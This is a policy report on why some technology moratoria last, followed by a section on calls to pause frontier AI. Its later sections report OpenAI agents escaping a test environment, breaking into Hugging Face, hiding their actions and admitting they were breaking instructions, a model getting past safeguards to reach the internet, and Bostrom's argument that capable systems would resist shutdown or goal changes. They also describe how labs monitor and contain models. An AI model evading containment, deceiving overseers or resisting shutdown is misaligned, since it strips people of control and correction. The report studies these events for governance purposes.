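Stopping is easier when there is a substitute. Heritable editing is the clearest example, since embryo screening already gives most couples what they want. But a substitute seems to help only when the people who would have to use it accept it. Two pauses on gain-of-function research ended even though critics had proposed safer research, and many virologists never accepted those alternatives.

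### Accidents, end dates and vetoes

Accidents helped the campaign against gain-of-function research most, from the laboratory mishaps of 2014 to the suspicions about the origin of COVID-19. But scientists gave up mirror bacteria without any accident, which is evidence against accidents as the explanation for why pauses last. A scandal may also achieve little, since the amendment that followed the Haida iron dumping was still not in force in late 2024.

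Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, finds that opponents of nuclear power and of certain medical trials still cite disasters from years or decades ago. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events change people's minds or give existing opponents a memorable example. The same uncertainty applies to the American politics of COVID-19, since some of those who demanded a ban already distrusted the scientists and agencies involved.

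California's moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired on the date set in the law, which fits the end-date explanation. The American budget rider on embryo editing counts against that explanation, because it also expires but Congress has renewed it for more than a decade. An end date probably matters less when renewal is routine, as it is for the rider, which Congress can include in the budgets it has to pass anyway. California's legislators would have needed to pass a separate bill to extend their moratorium.

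A veto protects whatever rule already exists. At the biodiversity convention, it protects two pauses and helped prevent a third. New restrictions can still pass where countries have a veto, as the consensus ban on blinding lasers did. Proposed restrictions can also fail without one. A moratorium on engineered wild species failed at IUCN in 2025, although no single member could block it.

Governments and scientists agreed to long pauses mainly when they had little to lose by stopping, and the rules for renewal or repeal then affected how long the pauses stayed in force. Having little to lose is the best single explanation, but it is also the easiest to fit to a case afterwards, because one can always say that people who stopped never wanted the technology much. The explanation is more convincing when the evidence for it came before the pause, as it did when Monsanto renounced sterile seeds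 seven months before governments acted.

### What comparative studies have found

Herzog and Parson's twelve cases help to explain why a pause meant for learning seldom lasts. Seven of the twelve fit one of their three types cleanly:

| Type | Clean cases |
|---|---|
| Managing a risk | Recombinant DNA; gain-of-function research |
| Conflict over principle | Fetal research |
| Aid to bargaining | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear testing; oil and gas on the US–Mexico sea border; a class of trade complaints about intellectual property |

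The other five pauses, including those on whaling and human cloning, are mixtures. Scientists ended their own pauses on recombinant DNA and flu research within about a year, while the freeze on Antarctic claims and the pause on whaling have lasted for decades. The difference is partly by design, since people who pause to assess a danger expect to finish assessing it. Anyone who wants a pause of many years for that purpose has to explain what would take so long to learn.

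Evidence may not end a pause that people support for other reasons. The whaling commission's own scientists have repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risking extinction. Opponents who think whaling is wrong in itself responded by criticising the methods or doubting that anyone could enforce the catch limits.

Herzog and Parson also warn that a moratorium can be so specific that scientists develop methods it does not cover. Some cloning laws, for example, did not cover newer techniques. They conclude that a moratorium cannot settle a dispute by itself, and that a resolution depends mostly on the risk assessment, political contest or negotiation that goes on while it is in force.

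*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason, not only through formal moratoria. Its examples include radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet computer network, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The causes varied widely. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, while bureaucratic rivalry delayed the Indian nuclear programme.

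Only a few of these cases reflect concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Maas still concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their rational interests. Restraint by a single country came more easily when a technology needed many years of work before it produced anything useful, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first condition fits how easily scientists gave up mirror bacteria, which needed many years of work to become useful, and how reluctantly police gave up face surveillance, which did not.

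The research group AI Impacts asked a narrower question. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even most of the research.
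- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it or regulated it so heavily that new plants became uneconomic, at a cost of up to tens of billions of dollars a year.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three studies, thinks social norms are powerful when enforceable rules support them. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for rejecting something good.

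Limits on use can also hold back the technology itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as engineers built more of them. Opposition and regulation then slowed construction, so engineers learned less and costs rose. The pause on ocean fertilisation also held back the technology, but the pause on heritable editing, which allowed laboratory research, did not. A pause that forbids research is therefore likely to last longer, but for the bad reason that nobody finds out whether the danger was real.

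Informal restraint may also depend on very few people. In 2006, the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an article on cooling the planet with aerosols, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa's main doubt about the three cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technology. A cooler planet would be worth trillions, but no company could charge for it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other candidates, such as airships and some uses of nuclear explosions in construction, but says that nobody at the organisation has investigated them. The project's conclusions rest on three case studies, and in each of them much of the benefit would have gone to the public.

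### The claim that whatever can be built will be built

Some writers think that pauses only delay a technology. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes this idea precise as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting one line of research only delays the result, because general progress will eventually make even a small effort sufficient.

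The conjecture has no deadline. It also concerns capabilities, which Bostrom says people might obtain but never use. Every pause in the table is therefore compatible with it, as a 500-year pause would be. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false, for example if people never develop some technology that they could have developed.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Their first argument is that inventors often reach the same result independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray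 filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Their second argument is that isolated societies develop similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids before they met.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, so a pause that binds one laboratory will achieve little. It doesn't show whether a pause that binds everyone would work, because nobody was trying to hold back aluminium or the telephone. The second argument is weaker because the Spanish arrived with ocean-going ships, steel and guns, none of which the Aztecs had. Even if the Aztecs would have developed all three eventually, they were centuries behind, which is a longer delay than any campaigner has asked for.

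Barnett and colleagues also cite restrictions that failed, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption in the 1990s. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. They accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but note that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

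The claim is much harder to refute in that form, and it resembles the conclusion that long pauses are mostly those that required giving up little. No technology in the table both offered such gains and was durably paused. Autonomous weapons come closest to offering them, and governments have refused to pause. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for a pattern in so few cases, especially if any pause that holds can be dismissed as a delay.

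Both sides use nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Maas counts between 31 and 38 weapons programmes that states began or considered, and notes that they abandoned most of them. The knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons still exists, but only nine states have them. Some states that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea and Taiwan, were under American pressure and had American support that partly substituted for a bomb of their own.

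The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, plots the length of about 40 large-scale prohibitions from the past thousand years against their starting dates, and concludes that bans have become shorter and amount to postponements. But the chart includes only bans that had ended. A ban that began twenty years before Kelly drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than twenty years, while a medieval ban could appear after lasting for centuries. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become shorter. Kelly's method would also leave out all three durable pauses in the table, because none has ended.

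Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example shows that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade, but not that anyone could have kept penicillin from patients once people knew what it did. Grace also lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, but two of these are poor examples. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, and technical difficulty explains much of the delay in gene drives.

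Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes the work of the journalist Karen Hao, who calls talk of inevitability a political choice that closes off debate and protects a few companies. Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence wrong.

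### Too few cases, and mostly famous ones

The table's nine cases are too few to separate eight yes-or-no explanations, which can combine in 256 ways. Several explanations also occur together. Heritable editing, for example, has a chokepoint, a substitute and little demand, so nobody can tell from that case alone which matters most. The cases are also not independent, because the organisers of later pauses copied the 1974 pause.

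All nine technologies became the subject of a public campaign, and most are famous, so the sample leaves out technologies that a company or ministry dropped quietly. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that nobody built are little known. But many abandoned projects were impractical or too expensive, and counting them as restraint would make restraint look easier than it is.

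Older cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the facts are often uncertain. Maas says the Japanese shogunate's ban on firearms lasted 250 years, Kelly says it lasted a century, and some historians doubt that it was a real ban. Sandberg finds little evidence for the Ottoman ban on printing, which is also often cited.

The most serious difficulty is that a pause may last only because the work was hard or unprofitable. The best evidence against this is a case where someone wanted to go ahead and could not. Kawaoka could not restart his flu experiments in 2013 until American funding rules allowed it, and San Diego's police suspended a working face recognition programme because of California's moratorium. In Russia, Denis Rebrikov wanted to implant edited embryos but did not get official approval. Nobody comparable has come forward for sterile seeds, the longest pause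 in the table.

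## Calls to pause frontier AI

No government has paused frontier AI, and no group of companies has agreed to pause together. Campaigners called for a halt in an open letter in 2023 and a public statement in 2025, and two members of Congress wrote one into a bill in 2026. The only pauses so far have been by OpenAI, which twice stopped part of its training in 2026 after its models got out of the environments meant to contain them.

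### The six-month letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and products already on sale could continue, and that the request concerned only "a very small pool" of developers.

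The Decoder lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with three researchers from Google's DeepMind. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also objected to propaganda and the automation of jobs. It cited human cloning, heritable genome editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics as evidence that societies can stop developing a technology. Cloning and genome editing are reasonable examples of restraint, though few people stood to gain much from either. Gain-of-function research is a poor example because by 2023 both pauses on it had ended in reviews that let the work continue.

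No laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company had set that schedule itself. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July, Musk announced xAI, an AI company he had incorporated about two weeks before the letter appeared.

### The superintelligence statement of 2025

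The institute's next appeal had no time limit. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Superintelligence usually means AI vastly more capable than people.

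Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists supporters as varied as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

A signatory writing in Asia Times insists that the statement calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one called for in 2023. By this report's definition it is a moratorium, because it has conditions for ending. These two conditions are almost the same as those the organisers of the 2015 summit set for heritable genome editing, and in both cases nobody is responsible for deciding when they are met. They would also be very hard to satisfy, so a government that adopted the statement might find that its moratorium had become a ban, as happened with whaling.

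### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

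The condition for ending the pause is more practical than the one in the 2025 statement. Congress could meet it alone by creating and funding the agency, without waiting for scientists to agree.

The definition of what would be banned is less careful. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The new agency would supervise the destruction of such systems. *Reason* magazine objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That is a plausible reading of the summary, since current models already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work.

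Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that when the sponsors announced the bill, they had not released its text and its support was unclear. They introduced it later that month. It has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. *Reason* reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

| Call | What would stop | When it could resume | Result by December 2026 |
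|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | No laboratory paused |
| Public statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No government has adopted it |
| Senate data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new American data centres | Once Congress passes safeguards | Not law |
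| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI temporarily | Advanced AI could resume under a new regulator's rules | Not law |

### Weights that nobody can recall

Irreversibility is easiest to establish for the release of model weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run, copy and retrain the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, points out that no developer can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public.

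In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Later that year, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest Llama 2 chat model so that it would seldom refuse harmful requests.

A released model is not dangerous just because its weights cannot be recalled. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights, and recommended monitoring instead. The irreversibility argument also supports a much narrower pause than campaigners have asked for. If the concern is that published weights cannot be recalled, developers would need to delay publication but could continue training.

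### Control that people might not regain

The claim about loss of control is more serious and much harder to test. Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system with almost any goal would achieve less of it if people switched the system off or changed the goal, so a capable system would have a reason to prevent both. In his argument, a system far more capable than people would succeed, and people would get no second attempt.

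The incidents of 2026 give some support to the first step. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assigned task. Axios reports that they tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

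The second step remains a forecast. People stopped these agents, and a model that cheats on a test is far from one that all of humanity could not switch off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions adopt AI gradually enough to notice failures and correct them. The summer's breaches support both sides. OpenAI received a warning and responded, but a two-week delay in noticing would matter a great deal with a more capable system.

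### Economies and armies that depend on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the fullest argument from entrenchment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A country or company that refused to replace people with AI would lose ground to those that did. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way without any AI rebelling, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

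Some ordinary political entrenchment is already visible. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million.

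But people can usually end their dependence on a technology, even when doing so is difficult. San Diego, for example, switched off its licence-plate readers. Dependence on AI would be irreversible only if people lost the power to decide to end it, as well as the habit of doing without AI. That has not happened, and nobody knows how to tell in advance when it would.

### The lives that delay would cost

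Bostrom now gives the most developed argument against a long pause. His 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares ordinary mortality to a fatal condition and building superintelligence to risky surgery that might cure it.

In the simplest version of his argument, Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would cure disease and ageing. Everyone would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it gives an average of 1,400(1 − *p*) years, which exceeds 40 whenever *p* is below about 97 per cent.

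That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which is not the choice a moratorium offers. A rough calculation of the same type shows what a single year's wait would have to achieve. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose that waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from *p* to *p* − *r*. Then:

- Building now brings a share 1 − *p* of today's people to the good outcome.
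- Building in a year brings 0.9925(1 − *p* + *r*).

Waiting a year saves more lives than it loses when *r*, the resulting reduction in the risk *p*, is more than about 0.0075(1 − *p*). If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay must lower it by about 0.7 percentage points. Many lives would be lost during the delay, but a pause that taught people much about safety would easily save more.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for improvements in safety, differences in quality of life and a preference for benefits that come sooner. In these models, the best policy is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is partly because researchers could learn most about a system's safety once they had it to study. Charlier made the same objection to waiting when discussing engineered crops.

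Supporters of a pause reply that Bostrom's paper counts only people who are already alive. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Supporters also say that the 1,400-year life is a guess, and that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it, which is why the 2025 statement requires public support.

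The plan to pause late also has a practical weakness. It assumes that a finished but unreleased system will stay contained, but OpenAI's models escaped during testing and training.

### Rivals and stored-up computing power

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the 2023 letter, arguing that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". His objection applies to any pause the signatories were likely to get, though not to the one they requested, in which all key developers would stop. In 2023 nobody had a plan for stopping Chinese developers, and in the worked example at the start of this report, waiting lost its advantage once others were as likely as not to go ahead.

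The third reply is that computing power would accumulate during a pause, making progress more abrupt afterwards. Altman argued in February 2023 that building powerful AI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, partly because there would be fewer spare chips to exploit. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. If available computing power kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, laboratories could resume with training runs 16 to 25 times larger than their last ones.

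This is close to a worst case. Much of the growth came from companies spending more, and they would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train on them. The jump would also bring AI to where it would have been without the pause, though people would have less time to adapt to each step. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that leapt forward after an interruption and found no clear example.

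The rules of a pause can also reduce the risk of a sudden jump in training when it ends. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) in March. Halting construction would limit the number of chips that sit idle during a pause. A regulator could then let training grow in stages after the pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Several companies had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Sanders's office quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the models outpaced its safeguards, and similar language from OpenAI and Meta in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to stop unilaterally, reasoning that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

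On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk framework.

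OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems better and to extend its monitoring, which now uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must stop the run. The company resumed reinforcement learning but kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

Sanders's office said two weeks later that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their promises. That was too harsh on OpenAI. Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, who considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

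On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, an internal research model got past the new safeguards and gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

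| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face breach; signs of critical hacking ability | A research model reached the internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Fixes validated and further attacks simulated |
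| Afterwards | Largest planned run stayed on hold | The model involved did not resume training |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the rules that followed, under which frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, released during the second pause, OpenAI says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

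These were converted pauses on a very small scale. OpenAI learned from them quickly because it knew what had gone wrong and could test a fix, unlike the American officials who spent three years trying to estimate the risk of virus experiments. But the company decided what to stop, judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, and could have resumed at any time. It told the public about the August pause only afterwards.

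OpenAI's competitors kept working during its two-week pause. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks is too short for OpenAI to fall far behind, but it could do so during a year-long pause.

A binding collective pause would need the same start date, scope and outside judge for everyone. Altman seems to see the need. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he raised the possibility of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with rivals might be hard to reach. OpenAI has since endorsed "pacing the frontier" through joint action by laboratories and government intervention. It promised concrete proposals "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

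### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they accepted:

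- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems and to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies have until the end of the month to form the internal teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027.

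None of the four layers requires a company to stop training, whatever the auditor finds. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. The accord was therefore adopted without a pause, although arrangements of this kind usually follow one.

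### A few leading developers, with open models close behind

The comparison of earlier technologies suggested that a pause is easier to keep when few people can break it. Frontier AI fits this condition fairly well. Five of the six companies that signed the accord compete to build the most capable models. Including Amazon and the leading Chinese developers, perhaps a dozen companies could train something close to the frontier. Molecular biologists in 1974 were more numerous, though they had much less money at stake.

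Companies that agree to stop may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to limit output together. TechSpot reports that Altman has already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit by supporting a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. A pause would be easier to organise among a small number of developers, but governments may have to order or permit it.

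Models with downloadable weights are a bigger problem. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. If closed laboratories had stopped for six months while open developers kept up their pace, Kimi's successors would have caught up with those closed models after about three months, and anyone could then have downloaded an equally capable model.

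That is probably too pessimistic. Trailing developers can copy the leaders' methods and train on their outputs, so their progress would slow if the leaders stopped. The leaders also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the real gap is wider than three months. But a pause of any length would have to include open developers, and it could not withdraw weights already published.

### Chips as a chokepoint

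The best reason to think a pause could be enforced is that so few companies supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A ban on embryo editing is harder to enforce this way because the work can be done in any of thousands of clinics.

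So far governments have used this chokepoint to get ahead of rivals. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, a bipartisan bill that went to a Senate committee on 30 April 2026 would deny all export licences for the most powerful chips to "countries of concern". It would also exempt trusted American companies from some licensing. The bill would slow AI development in China but not AI development as a whole.

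The United States has also loosened its controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

Chips also become a weaker chokepoint over time, because developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after five years, the minimum for a durable pause as defined here, a developer could reach today's frontier with less than a hundredth of the chips needed now. Progress would slow if a pause also stopped the large experiments that reveal better methods, but the limit on computing power would still have to fall each year, and regulators would soon have to look for much smaller groups of machines.

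### What a billion users would have to give up

Governments and scientists have mostly agreed to long pauses when they had little to lose. Sterile seeds, for example, had no customers when governments agreed to pause them. Frontier AI is a very poor candidate by that standard, because OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people a week used its products.

Public acceptance of a pause depends largely on what users would lose. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left existing products on the market, so users would have missed only the improvements, which the public might accept. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development and 73 per cent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Sanders and Casar's bill could take more away from users if its definition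 of superintelligence covers models they already rely on.

The companies and their investors would lose the most from a pause, since they have paid for data centres expecting much better models. In this respect AI resembles face surveillance, where legislators loosened restrictions under pressure from people who wanted the technology.

AI tools may be a partial substitute for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute argues that they could solve many pressing problems without it, and a specialised system may be enough for many medical or scientific tasks. Embryo screening was a similar substitute that helped the pause on heritable editing. But most couples accept screening, whereas the leading laboratories have said since their founding that they want general systems.

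### Rival states

Military rivalry ended most hopes of a pause on autonomous weapons, and it is at least as strong in frontier AI. American politicians of both parties treat the lead over China as a matter of national security. The accord has no Chinese signatory. A country that stopped alone would also give up the economic gains.

Rivalry might be weaker if governments came to share Bostrom's fear. An army gains from deploying a better drone, but a government that builds an AI system nobody can control loses along with everyone else. Mirror bacteria are closer to the second case, since they could infect the attacker's own people. If rival governments believed AI posed this kind of danger, each would have a reason to stop even if it distrusted the others. But AI just short of the dangerous point would be extremely valuable, and nobody can say exactly where that point is.

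OpenAI says it will support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". No such process exists, and unlike the parties to the weapons convention, governments have not begun negotiating a text for one.

### Checking whether anyone is cheating

A data centre for frontier training, like a nuclear test, is hard to hide from other countries, because it can use as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph it. But other governments cannot tell from the building whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

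In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a coded record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips, collect their records and repeat short parts of the run to see whether the account produces the same weights.
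4. Governments keep track of who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can assemble a large number without inspection.

With this method, inspectors could check a small random sample of chips instead of watching every one. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so the sample would probably include at least one of them. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the chips in a country, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run.

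No government has adopted such a system, and chips already in use were not built for it. Shavit designed it for very large runs, so it would become less useful as developers needed fewer chips. Reinforcement learning also complicates this because a model spends much of that training stage attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House accord might gain useful experience, but those companies will be paying them and have agreed to be checked. Inspectors in a rival state would face a developer with something to hide. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its own agents had done in July, even though it had every reason to watch them and full access to the machines.
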